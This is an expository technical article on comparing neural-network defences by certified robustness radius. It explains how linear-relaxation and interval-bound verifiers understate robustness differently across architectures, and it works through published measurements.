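# Comparing neural network defences by certified robustness radius when their architectures differ

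## What a certified radius is and what two radii show about two models

A certified robustness radius is a distance around an input within which a classifier provably keeps the same answer. Researchers want such proofs because a neural network that sorts images almost perfectly may still fail on a picture that, to a person, looks identical to one it gets right. They have proposed many defences, which are ways of building or training a network to make it harder to fool. The certified radius is an attractive way to rank these defences because it is a single number, larger is better, and no future attack can reduce it. But most methods for computing it work through the network's weights, and they underestimate the true distance more on some networks than on others. Competing defences often use different architectures, so part of the difference between their radii may come from the proof method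 and not from the defence.

### Classifiers and distances

A classifier takes an input, such as a picture stored as pixel values, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is that score minus the second-highest, and the prediction changes where the margin reaches zero. An adversarial example is a correctly classified input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong.

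Papers mostly measure "slightly" with one of two distances. The l2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel. All the points within distance ε of an input form a ball around it, though the l-infinity "ball" is really a cube because each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so a corner of the l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 lies at an l2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Comparing an l2 radius with an l-infinity radius is therefore meaningless. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, papers usually write l-infinity radii as fractions of 255, the top of the brightness scale, so a radius of 2/255 allows each colour value to change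 by up to two steps.

The networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and passes the result through an activation function. The most common activation function in this literature is the ReLU, which outputs max(0, y) for a sum y. A ReLU neuron is on when its sum is positive; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. A network's architecture consists of its width (the number of neurons in a layer), its depth (the number of layers) and the wiring between layers. As long as no neuron switches between on and off, the whole network is a linear function of its input and proofs about it are easy. Moving the input makes neurons switch, and the number of possible on/off combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

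### True, certified and attack radius

The true radius at an input is the distance to the nearest point where the classifier assigns a different class. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, define it as the infimum of ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ that receive a different class from x, and set it to zero if the classifier misclassifies x. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call the distance to the closest adversarial example the "minimum adversarial distortion". Computing the true radius exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so researchers usually bound it from above and below unless the network is small or specially trained.

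An attack searches for adversarial examples, usually by following the gradient of the network's loss. If it finds one at distance a, called the attack radius, the true radius is at most a. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, points out that a failed attack does not prove that the network is robust, because an adversarial example may exist where the attack did not search. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared a strong attack with an exact search on a network small enough for exact answers. Where the exact search finished, the nearest adversarial example in l-infinity distance was about 12% closer on average than the one the attack had found, and in many individual cases it was 30% or 40% closer.

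A certificate closes in from below. Fix a radius ε and compute a number that is provably no larger than the smallest margin anywhere in the ball. If the number is positive, no point in the ball changes the answer. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, then run a binary search over ε and keep the largest value that passes. That value is the certified radius. The computed number normally falls below the actual smallest margin, so it reaches zero while the real margin still has room to spare, and the search stops too early. It never stops too late. Hence, at every correctly classified input:

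0 ≤ certified radius ≤ true radius ≤ attack radius

A complete verifier would answer every such question exactly, given enough time. With a time limit, it leaves some unanswered, like any other certificate.

Papers usually fix ε and report certified accuracy rather than a radius for each input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method proves robust at ε. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network still classifies correctly after an attack limited to ε. Robust accuracy, the share that is actually both correct and robust at ε, lies between the two.

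The average certified radius is the mean certified radius over the test set, with each misclassified input counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε, because each input adds a thin strip running from zero to its certified radius. There is nothing wrong with the definition itself, but Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, object to using it for randomized smoothing, an important family of defences.

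### When the order carries over

Weng and colleagues call the true radius divided by the certified radius the approximation ratio. It is never below 1, and a ratio of 1 means an exact certificate. Turned round, the definition reads:

certified radius = true radius / approximation ratio

One network can have a larger certified radius than another because it is more robust or because its certified radius is closer to its true radius. In a hypothetical example, network A has a certified radius of 0.06 and network B has one of 0.05. If the approximation ratio is 2 for both, the true radii are 0.12 and 0.10, so A is more robust. If the ratio is 1.5 for A and 2.5 for B, the true radii are 0.09 and 0.125, so B is more robust despite its smaller certified radius.

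The general condition follows by multiplying out. A's lead in certified radius is also a lead in true radius exactly when

certified radius of A / certified radius of B > ratio of B / ratio of A

In the bad case above, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is about 1.67. Looseness alone doesn't affect the ranking. A certificate that was always exactly one tenth of the true radius would be a poor guarantee, but it would still rank models perfectly. The ranking goes wrong when this ratio differs enough between models, and the smaller the lead, the smaller the difference needed to reverse it.

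The ratio of the true radius to the certified radius cannot be calculated without knowing the true radius, but it is at most the attack radius divided by the certified radius. In the MNIST experiments of *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), this upper bound ranged from 1.5 to 5 for networks with ordinary or adversarial training and stayed below 1.5 for networks trained to be certifiable. If all we know is that two networks' ratios lie between 1 and 5, we can trust the order of their certified radii only when one is more than five times the other.

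Weng and colleagues proved a limit on the ratio that a certificate can guarantee for every network. Their theorem concerns the l1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a ratio better than roughly the natural logarithm of n for every ReLU network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that logarithm is about 9. The proof turns a known hard problem, finding the fewest sets that together contain every element of a list, into a question about a network. Input coordinates represent the sets and hidden neurons represent the elements, so the smallest change that flips the output corresponds to the smallest collection of sets that covers the list.

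This is a worst-case result for one norm, l1. The ratio may be close to 1 for a given network, and the theorem does not apply to slow exact methods. But for l1 it rules out the easy fix of a fast certificate whose error stays within a fixed factor for networks of any size.

### An ordering rule that needs no ratio

There is one comparison that always holds. Suppose A's certified radius at some input is larger than B's attack radius at the same input. Then

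true radius of A ≥ certified radius of A > attack radius of B ≥ true radius of B

and A is provably the more robust of the two at that input. The approximation ratio appears nowhere in the argument, and neither do width, depth or training. It does not matter how anyone obtained the certificate, as long as it is sound. The two measurements must only refer to the same input, the same norm and the same scaling of pixel values.

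Three invented models show how it works:

| Model | Certified radius | Attack radius |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4.5 | not measured |

B has a larger certified radius than A, but A has a larger attack radius than B. The table doesn't show which is more robust, because the true radii could be 4.8 for A and 3.2 for B, or 2.2 for A and 3.8 for B. Deciding between them requires a better certificate or a better attack. For instance, an attack that broke A at 2.9 would show that B is more robust. C is more robust than B, because C's certified radius of 4.5 is larger than B's attack radius of 4. C can't yet be ranked against A, which might be robust all the way to 5.

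The rule survives averaging. If A's average certified radius exceeds B's average attack radius over the same test inputs, with misclassified inputs counted as zero on both sides, then A's average true radius is larger too. This says nothing about any particular input. Carlini and colleagues trained one small network in the ordinary way and again with adversarial training, which feeds the network perturbed inputs that an attack has found. They then used a complete verifier to find the nearest adversarial example for given pairs of an image and a wrong class. In the 35 cases where the verifier finished on both versions, the average distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165. Yet in 7 of the 35 the adversarially trained version had the smaller distance, by 12.8% on average. (The verifier ran out of time on one version or the other in the remaining 55 of 90 cases, so the 35 are not a random sample either.)

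The rule for robust accuracy is that if A's certified accuracy at ε exceeds B's accuracy under attack at the same ε, A has the higher robust accuracy on that test set. This version is often easier to use because it needs no attack radius for inputs that the attack failed to break, which count as correct.

Tjeng and colleagues supply a real case in which the order of two certificates was wrong. They examined two convolutional networks for MNIST, a small one with 4,804 ReLU neurons and a large one with 48,064, both trained to be certifiable at an l-infinity radius of 0.3. An earlier certificate and a standard gradient attack already gave a lower and an upper limit on each network's robust accuracy. Their own complete verifier then narrowed the limits almost to a point. Converted from error rates to accuracies, the figures are:

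| Network | Earlier certificate | Gradient attack | Complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | at least 64.97% | at most 77.30% | exactly 74.21% |
| Large | at least 58.02% | at most 80.30% | 75.81% to 75.88% |

The small network was seven points ahead by certified accuracy, but the large one is actually ahead by about a point and a half. The ordering rule left the pair undecided on the earlier figures, like A and B in the invented table, because 64.97 does not exceed 80.30 and 58.02 does not exceed 77.30. With the complete verifier's figures, the rule ranks the large network higher because 75.81 exceeds 74.21. This result ranks the two models, not their architectures, because the researchers trained the small network themselves and took the large one from earlier work, so the training settings may not have matched.

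Even a complete verifier can fail to settle which of two networks is more robust. At a radius of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks that share the small architecture but were trained differently. The network trained to be certifiable has a robust accuracy of exactly 95.62%. The verifier hit its time limit on some images for the adversarially trained network, so that network's robust accuracy is only known to be between 92.79% and 95.79%. The certifiable network is almost three points ahead in certified accuracy, but the adversarially trained network could be more robust by up to 0.17 points.

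Ranking by attack radius alone is no safer. Weng and colleagues list certified, exact and attack radii for two toy MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer. The exact l-infinity radii average 0.0777 for the two-layer network and 0.0682 for the three-layer one. The attack radii average 0.0806 and 0.0811, which puts the networks in the wrong order. The certified radii from their faster method average 0.0309 and 0.0229. These give the right order here but exaggerate the difference, making the two-layer network's radius 35% larger instead of 14%.

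### Comparing guarantees and comparing robustness

Whether any of this counts as an error depends on what the comparison is for. Two certified radii are enough to establish which model has the stronger proved guarantee, but establishing which model is more robust requires further evidence.

The case for comparing guarantees is strongest when someone needs a proof. Suppose an operator must show that a system will not change its answer under any perturbation up to ε. The operator cannot use robustness that nobody can demonstrate, so a network with a true radius of 5 and a certified radius of 2 counts as having a radius of 2. The history of unproved defences gives some reason to demand proof. Carlini and colleagues noted that new attacks had already broken over half of the defences in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference.

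A certificate is also a stricter claim than a reported accuracy under attack. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, observe that a single counterexample inside the certified radius refutes a certificate, but no single adversarial example can refute a reported accuracy, which already allows for failures. From this point of view, the looseness of the verifier's bound is part of what is being compared. If a narrower network or a different activation function lets the verifier prove more, the larger radius is a real advantage and needs no correction. Carlini and colleagues suggest as much when they say that users in safety-critical settings may choose to design networks that suit the verifier.

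A guarantee, though, depends on the verifier and the computing budget as well as the network. The certified accuracy of Tjeng and colleagues' large network rose from 58.02% to 75.81% without any change to its weights. A ranking of guarantees can therefore go out of date even if the networks stay the same.

For someone comparing robustness, looseness is measurement error. A researcher who wants to know whether depth helps, or whether one training method beats another, is asking about the true radius, and a verifier's failure to certify a larger radius does not make a network easier to fool. If the error depends on the architecture, it can lower one network's certified radii on nearly every test image, and in that case averaging over more images does not remove it.

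Certified radii are still useful here because they can only understate a network's robustness, whereas attacks can only overstate it. A large enough difference also settles which network is more robust. Weng and colleagues propose using their bounds to evaluate defences, and report that adversarial training raised the average certified radius of a three-layer MNIST network, with 1,024 neurons per layer, from 0.022 to 0.173. Attacks on the undefended network succeeded at an average distance of 0.148. Since 0.173 is larger, the defended network is provably more robust on average, provided the two averages cover the same images (they come from separate tables). With four layers, the certified radius rose from 0.008 to 0.112, a factor of more than thirteen, but attacks on the undefended network needed an average distance of 0.130. The certificate therefore does not prove that the defence helped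 there, though it very probably did.

The two questions can have opposite answers. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained pairs of networks with the same seven-layer convolutional architecture. The teacher in each pair received adversarial training. The student learned to reproduce the teacher's outputs while minimising a computed bound on its own worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, the teacher had 72.41% accuracy under attack and the student 68.39%. A modern complete verifier proved the student robust on 65.08% of the test images. It proved the teacher robust on none of the first ten within a 1,000-second limit, and the researchers estimated the teacher's certified accuracy at about zero.

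The student is the better choice for anyone who needs a guarantee, but neither network has been proven more robust than the other. The student's robust accuracy is between 65.08% and 68.39%, while the teacher's could be anything up to 72.41%, and the attack results suggest that the teacher is more robust. The two networks have the same width and depth, so training alone was enough to give one the better guarantee and the other the better attack results.

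## Linear relaxation: how unstable neurons and weights set the radius

Linear relaxation computes a certified radius by bounding the network's output between two linear functions of its input. The minimum of a linear function over a ball has a simple formula, so the only difficulty is the neurons that may switch on or off inside the ball. The method replaces each of these neurons with a pair of straight lines, which introduces some error. The error depends on how many neurons may switch, how widely their inputs can range and how large the weights after them are, all of which vary with architecture and training.

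### Fast-Lin step by step

Fast-Lin, Weng and colleagues' version of linear relaxation, takes an input x₀, a trial radius ε and one wrong class. It first subtracts the wrong class's last-layer weights from those of the predicted class, so that the network has a single output, the margin of the predicted class over the wrong one.

1. **Bound each neuron's input.** A first-layer neuron with weights w and constant b receives w·x + b. Over the ball this ranges exactly from w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖ to w·x₀ + b + ε‖w‖. For an l-infinity ball, ‖w‖ is the sum of the absolute weights; for an l2 ball it is their ordinary length. Call the two ends l and u.
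2. **Sort the neurons.** A neuron with l ≥ 0 is always on, one with u ≤ 0 is always off, and one with l < 0 < u is unstable.
3. **Replace the unstable ones.** Neurons that are always on or always off are already linear and stay as they are. For an unstable neuron with input y, Fast-Lin uses two parallel lines:

   u/(u − l) · y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l)

Fast-Lin bounds an unstable neuron's ReLU between two parallel lines over its input interval [l, u]. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over that interval, and the lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin. The next layer forms weighted sums of these outputs. To bound a sum from below, Fast-Lin uses the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative. The resulting bound is linear in the previous layer's values, and substituting layer by layer turns it into a linear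 function of the input x. This process supplies l and u for the next layer's neurons, which the method needs before it can relax that layer. It repeats these steps until it reaches the margin.

The outcome is a closed-form lower bound on the margin anywhere in the ball:

lower bound = A·x₀ + c − ε‖A‖ − S

S = sum of |a| × (−ul)/(u − l) over the unstable neurons with a < 0

Here A holds the input's coefficients after multiplying back through the layers, c collects the constants, and ‖A‖ is the same kind of norm as in step 1. The number a is a neuron's effective weight, the factor that multiplies its output on the way to the margin. In a network with one hidden layer, a is the neuron's output weight. With more layers, it also includes the weights and slopes between the neuron and the output.

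A, c and S depend on ε through l and u, so no formula gives the largest ε that keeps the bound positive. Fast-Lin searches for it instead, recomputing every layer's bounds at each trial value. The certified radius is the smallest result over all wrong classes.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show the error. Let the margin be

2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with x₀ = (0, 0) and an l-infinity ball. The two ReLU outputs never add up to more than 2ε, so the margin first reaches zero at ε = 1, which is the true radius. Fast-Lin computes l = −2ε and u = 2ε for both neurons, which makes both unstable with slope ½. Both effective weights are −1, so each neuron adds ε to S. The linear part takes away another ε, the bound is 2 − 3ε, and the certified radius is 2/3. At the corner (ε, ε), one can see where the extra ε comes from. The second neuron's input there is zero and so is its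 output, but its upper line has height ε.

### The slack of one unstable neuron

The vertical distance between the two lines is −ul/(u − l) at every point of the interval. The ReLU lies between them, touching the lower line at zero and the upper line at both ends, so the error is at most this distance whichever line Fast-Lin uses. The neuron's own relaxation can therefore lower the margin bound by at most |a| times this distance.

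This distance depends on where zero falls in the interval. With l = −1 and u = 1 it is 0.5, but with l = −0.1 and u = 1.9, an interval of the same width, it is 0.095. The relaxation is loosest for neurons that are near their switching point and have wide input ranges.

For a first-layer neuron, the error can be written explicitly in terms of ε and the weights. Let y₀ be the neuron's input at x₀, and let s = ε‖w‖. While s is smaller than |y₀|, the neuron is stable and adds no error. Once s exceeds |y₀|, the distance between the lines is (s² − y₀²)/(2s), which starts at zero and approaches s/2 as s grows. Small radii are therefore easy to certify, and the error grows as a larger radius makes more neurons unstable.

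The density of the weights matters too. Tang analysed a single hidden layer without constants, with clean inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution and an l-infinity ball. The average error in a neuron's lower bound is then at least

(Φ(εκ) − ½) × ‖w‖₂ × (εκ − 1/(εκ))

where Φ is the normal distribution function, ‖w‖₂ is the length of the neuron's weight vector and κ is the sum of its absolute weights divided by that length. κ is 1 for a neuron connected to a single input and √d for one that weighs all d inputs equally, or 28 for an image of 784 pixels. The formula is informative only when εκ exceeds 1. Beyond that point the guaranteed error grows with the radius, with the size of the weights and with their density.

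### What CROWN changes

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which keeps Fast-Lin's upper line but lets the slope of the lower line vary. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 never rises above the ReLU. CROWN sets the slope to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. With slope k, the area between the lower line and the ReLU is kl²/2 + (1 − k)u²/2. This is linear in k, so a slope of 0 or 1 always minimises it. Fast-Lin's slope of u/(u − l) does so only when u = |l|.

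A smaller area usually gives a better bound, but not at every point. At the bottom of the interval, the slope-1 line is off by |l|, while Fast-Lin's is off by only u|l|/(u − l). CROWN also leaves the two-neuron example at 2/3, because both effective weights are negative and the bound uses only the upper lines.

CROWN also handles activation functions other than the ReLU, but the choice of function affects how tight its bounds are. A ReLU whose input stays positive is exactly linear, so bounding it adds no error. An S-shaped function such as tanh curves on both sides of zero, so CROWN must enclose it between a chord and a tangent even when its input never changes sign. Zhang and colleagues trained three-layer MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer to similar accuracy with four activation functions. The average certified l-infinity radii were 0.0258 for ReLU, 0.0212 for sigmoid, 0.0136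 for arctan and 0.0118 for tanh. The ReLU network's radius is more than twice the tanh network's, but without attack radii for the same networks, we cannot tell how much of that difference reflects robustness rather than looser bounds.

### Why depth compounds the error

First-layer bounds are exact. From the second layer on, l and u include the error from every relaxed neuron in earlier layers, so the computed interval is usually wider than the neuron's true input range.

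Suppose a second-layer neuron's input really ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The neuron is always on, so it should add no error. If the first layer's error widens the computed range by 0.3 at each end, l becomes −0.2 and u becomes 1.2, and the method must treat the neuron as unstable, with lines 0.17 apart. For a neuron that really is unstable, with a range from −0.5 to 0.5, the same widening increases the distance between the lines from 0.25 to 0.4. Both errors pass through the next layer's weights and widen the intervals there, which makes more neurons unstable. Weng and colleagues remark that in deeper networks the neurons of the last few layers are likely to be unstable.

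The growth is easiest to see with plain intervals, a cruder way of bounding neurons. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) plots these intervals layer by layer for a deep, narrow network. The intervals' widths grew exponentially with depth, and removing weights suppressed the growth.

When the intervals are wide, the binary search returns a small radius. As ε grows, a deep network's margin bound falls faster than a shallow network's and reaches zero at a smaller ε, even if its real margin falls no faster.

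### Tang's bound and the phase transition

Tang proved a ceiling on the total error for relaxations that use parallel lines, as Fast-Lin does. The gap between the computed lower bound and the real minimum of the margin is at most

sum of |a| × (−ul)/(u − l) over all unstable neurons in all layers

The proof requires the upper and lower lines to be parallel. Multiplying back then gives upper and lower linear functions with identical coefficients, so the gap between them is the same at every input and equals the sum above. The real margin lies between these functions, so the error is at most this gap. In the two-neuron example, the bound on the error is 2ε and the actual error is ε.

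Tang then found that adding layers can make the error grow or shrink, depending on the size of the weights. The theorem covers only a very special network, in which every layer has d neurons (as many as the input has coordinates), every weight equals 1/d^p for some fixed p, and every constant is zero. It also assumes that the ball is an l-infinity ball and that l and u come from plain intervals. Each neuron adds up d values and multiplies the sum by 1/d^p, so an error shared by all neurons of one layer reaches the next multiplied by d^(1−p).

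- If p is above 1, this factor is below 1. With m layers the error is at most (ε/2) × d^(−m(p−1)), which vanishes as m grows.
- If p is below 1, the factor is above 1, and the expected error eventually exceeds any given number. This half of the theorem also assumes clean inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution and ε > 1/√d.

With d = 100, the error shrinks tenfold per layer at p = 1.5 and grows tenfold per layer at p = 0.5. Tang calls this a phase transition.

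The theorem shows that weight size can control the absolute error, but it is not a result about certified radii. All the error arises in the first layer. From the second layer on, every neuron receives non-negative values through positive weights, so it is always on and needs no relaxation, and the error never compounds through extra unstable neurons. The weights that multiply the error also multiply the network's output by the same factor, so the error stays a fixed fraction of the output at every depth. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten changes neither its predictions nor its radius. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a deeper network of this kind has a worse approximation ratio, and Tang reports no experiments on trained networks, whose weights have both signs.

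In the same paper, Tang proved that multiplying back all the way to the input can be arbitrarily worse than starting from a box around some middle layer's values. For example, if a first-layer neuron has l = −1 and u = 1, its output cannot be negative, so the interval for it starts at 0. Fast-Lin's lower line, however, drops to −½ when the neuron's input is −1, and large positive weights in later layers magnify the error. The tightest verifier setting therefore depends on the network, so applying the same setting to two models does not guarantee that they are treated alike.

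### What the Fast-Lin tables show

Weng and colleagues measured certified radii on networks of different depths. The figures below are averages over 100 test images, leaving out misclassified ones, and give the distance to one chosen wrong class: the runner-up, a random class or the least likely one. For MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer they also computed the exact l-infinity distance. Dividing the averages gives the approximation ratio:

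| Wrong class | Layers | Certified | Exact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 2 | 0.0191 | 0.0415 | 2.17 |
| Runner-up | 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0423 | 2.68 |
| Random | 2 | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 2.51 |
| Random | 3 | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 2.98 |
| Least likely | 2 | 0.0448 | 0.1171 | 2.61 |
| Least likely | 3 | 0.0304 | 0.1045 | 3.44 |

The third layer raised the ratio by 19–31%. For the random class, roughly half of the apparent loss of robustness came from the certificate. For the runner-up class, the certificate ranks the two networks in the wrong order. The three-layer network's exact distance is 2% larger, but its certified distance is 17% smaller. The 2% difference is small and there is only one trained network of each depth, but the two networks share their width, dataset and training recipe. Solving the relaxed problem exactly instead of in closed form barely helps. For the random class,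 it raises the certified distances only to 0.0319 and 0.0246.

For larger networks the exact distance was out of reach, and only attack radii are available as a check. These are the l-infinity figures for a random wrong class:

| Dataset | Layers × width | Certified | Attack | Attack / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 × 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.129 | 4.2 |
| MNIST | 3 × 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.148 | 6.7 |
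| MNIST | 4 × 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.130 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 × 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0235 | 13.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 × 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.0187 | 20.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 × 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0218 | 16.3 |

Among the six rows, only depth changes within the MNIST rows and between the five- and six-layer networks. After the third row, the dataset also changes and the width doubles. The seven-layer network in the last row has a larger certified radius than the six-layer network, perhaps because it is half as wide.

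In the MNIST rows, the certified radius with four layers is about a quarter of the radius with two, while the attack radius is almost the same at both depths. The other norms show the same pattern, with the ratio of attack radius to certified radius rising from 3.0 to 10.0 for l2 and from 4.4 to 10.9 for l1.

The attack figures do not prove that the true radius stayed the same, because the attack may have missed nearer adversarial examples on the four-layer network. If that network's approximation ratio were 2.5, as in the small two-layer network, its true radius would be about 0.02 and the attack would have overestimated it sixfold. That seems unlikely, because in the small networks, where the exact radius is known, the same attack's error grew with depth but was only 4% to 6% with two layers and 7% to 19% with three.

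A second piece of evidence is CLEVER, a score that estimates the radius by sampling gradients around the input, without proving a bound. In the small networks, it was about 55% of the exact distance at both depths for the random class. In the large MNIST networks, it rises slightly, from 0.071 to 0.072 to 0.079, while the certified radius falls sharply. Most of that fall therefore probably comes from the relaxation, but the exact share can't be calculated from these tables.

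Across the two tables, going from 20 to 1,024 neurons per layer leaves the two-layer certified radius at 0.031, while the attack radius rises from 0.081 to 0.129. With three layers, the certified radius falls slightly, from 0.0229 to 0.0222, while the attack radius rises from 0.081 to 0.148. If the wide networks are more robust, as the attacks and CLEVER both suggest, Fast-Lin's certified radius does not reflect it.

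CROWN certifies larger radii than Fast-Lin, and the gain is slightly greater on the deeper networks. Zhang and colleagues ran both methods on the same models and images and found that CROWN's l-infinity radii were about 16% larger for the three-layer MNIST network, 21% larger for the four-layer one, and 26% to 27% larger for the six- and seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks. This hardly changes the comparison between the MNIST networks, since the three-layer network's radius is 2.7 times the four-layer network's with Fast-Lin and 2.6 times with CROWN.

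How much an extra layer costs also depends on the training. Besides the ordinary and adversarially trained MNIST networks, Weng and colleagues certified ones that had received defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened class probabilities. With 1,024 neurons per layer and a random wrong class:

| Training | 3 layers | 4 layers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0221 | 0.0082 | −63% |
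| Defensive distillation | 0.0383 | 0.0204 | −47% |
| Adversarial | 0.1728 | 0.1121 | −35% |

At four layers, distillation multiplies the certified radius by about 2.5, but the distilled four-layer network still has a smaller radius than the undefended three-layer one. The extra layer alone could account for this, so comparing only those two models would misleadingly suggest that distillation did nothing or did harm. The adversarially trained networks have such large radii that they rank above the others even when depths differ.

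The depth penalty measured on undefended networks cannot be used to correct the radii of defended ones, because the penalty depends on how the network was trained. In the table, a fourth layer divides the radius by 2.7 after ordinary training but by 1.5 after adversarial training. Multiplying the adversarially trained four-layer network's radius by 2.7 would therefore raise it to 0.30, against 0.17 for its three-layer counterpart.

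For each network in all of these tables, Weng and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) that gave the best validation accuracy. The weight-decay settings ranged from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸. Networks of different depth may therefore also differ in how strongly training kept their weights small, and weight size directly affects the error.

### Measurements with newer tools

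α-CROWN, the most widely used descendant of CROWN, adjusts all the lower slopes by gradient steps to make the final bound as high as possible, instead of fixing each slope by a rule. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes a lower line that can rotate between slopes 0 and 1, and an upper line that stays the same as in Fast-Lin because no straight line fits more tightly from above. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), which presents a recent verification tool, uses the same upper line. Better slopes can narrow the interval between l and u in later layers, but for any given l and u, the error at the switching point is still −ul/(u − l).

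The newer methods gain more on some architectures than on others. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) compares certificates on recurrent networks. These networks read a text one element at a time and apply the same layer at every step, so distance along the text acts much like depth. At distance 1, α-CROWN certified 5.62 times the radius of plain intervals on a GRU and 4.22 times on an LSTM, two common recurrent designs. If the two models had had equal radii under intervals, the GRU's radius under α-CROWN would have been about a third larger than the LSTM's.

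Distance matters far more. On the LSTM, a linear relaxation that works forwards from the input certified a radius 2.37 times the interval radius at distance 1 and 246 times at distance 16. CROWN-IBP, which bounds the hidden neurons with intervals and uses linear relaxation only for the final output, certified no radius on any document at distance 128.

For l2 balls, α-CROWN can be very loose even on networks trained to be easy to certify. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) compares α-CROWN's margin bounds with the margins an attack reached on one MNIST network and two convolutional CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes. The bounds were extremely loose in almost all cases and fell fastest on the large CIFAR-10 network. This is partly because l and u describe each neuron as if the whole l2 budget went into moving that neuron alone. The neurons could not all be moved that far at once, so the errors add up across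 them. Training had kept the Lipschitz constants of all three networks small, and a simple bound from those constants was tighter than α-CROWN's.

SDP-CROWN, the method proposed in that paper, accounts for the shared budget and comes much closer to the attack, but its looseness also varies with training. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) averages margin bounds over 20 inputs and all nine wrong classes per input. The methods roughly agree at small radii, but as the radius grows, the bounds from α-CROWN and SDP-CROWN fall much faster than those from the paper's new method. The new method improves on SDP-CROWN only slightly for networks trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small, and much more for networks trained without that constraint. Replacing SDP-CROWN with the new method would therefore raise the certified radii of the unconstrained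 networks more, and could reverse a close ranking between the two groups.

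## Interval bounds: the effects of width, depth and training

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a cruder way to certify robustness than linear relaxation. It keeps one interval for each neuron and does not track how neurons depend on the same inputs, so it proves very little on most networks. It still matters for comparing defences because the leading certified training methods compute their loss with it, and this training can make its bounds almost exact. The looseness of IBP therefore depends even more on training than on width or depth.

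### Passing a box through the layers

An l-infinity ball is already a box, with one interval per input coordinate. IBP describes each interval by its centre c and its spread r, which is half the interval's length. A layer with weight matrix W and constants b turns them into

new centre = Wc + b

new spread = |W| r

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. To pass an interval through a ReLU, IBP applies the ReLU to both ends. The lower end of the final margin then takes the place of Fast-Lin's bound in the search over ε. Each trial costs about as much as running the network twice.

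For a single layer, this gives the smallest box that contains the outputs. The error comes from handing that box on to the next layer, because the real outputs fill only part of it. Take a network with two hidden neurons and no activation function:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = x₁ − x₂

margin = 2 + h₁ − h₂

Around the input (0, 0), the margin equals 2 + 2x₂, so the true radius is 1. IBP lets each hidden neuron vary by ±2ε and the margin by ±4ε, so its certified radius is ½. Its worst case combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which would require x₁ to be −ε and +ε at once. In the real network, x₁ reaches the margin along two paths with weights +1 and −1, which cancel. IBP takes absolute values at each layer, before the paths meet, so the weights add up to 2 instead. Linear relaxation would be exact here, since there is no ReLU to relax.

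### Propagation tightness

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this loss by comparing IBP's box with the smallest box that contains all of the network's outputs. For a deep linear network, which is a stack of weight matrices W₁ to W_L without activation functions, both have simple formulas:

spread of the smallest box = |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε

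spread of IBP's box = |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε

Here ε is a vector with the value ε in every coordinate. The formulas differ only in whether the absolute value is taken after the multiplication or before it. Propagation tightness, τ, is the first spread divided by the second, calculated separately for each output. In the example, τ is 2ε/4ε = ½.

In a linear network whose output is the margin, the approximation ratio is exactly 1/τ. The worst-case margin reaches zero when the spread equals the margin at the clean input, and IBP's spread reaches that value at τ times the true radius.

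ReLU networks need a local version. Mao and colleagues fix the activation pattern at a given input, drop the neurons that are off and apply the same formula to the linear network that remains:

τ = |W_L D_{L−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁| 1 / (|W_L| D_{L−1} ⋯ D₁ |W₁| 1)

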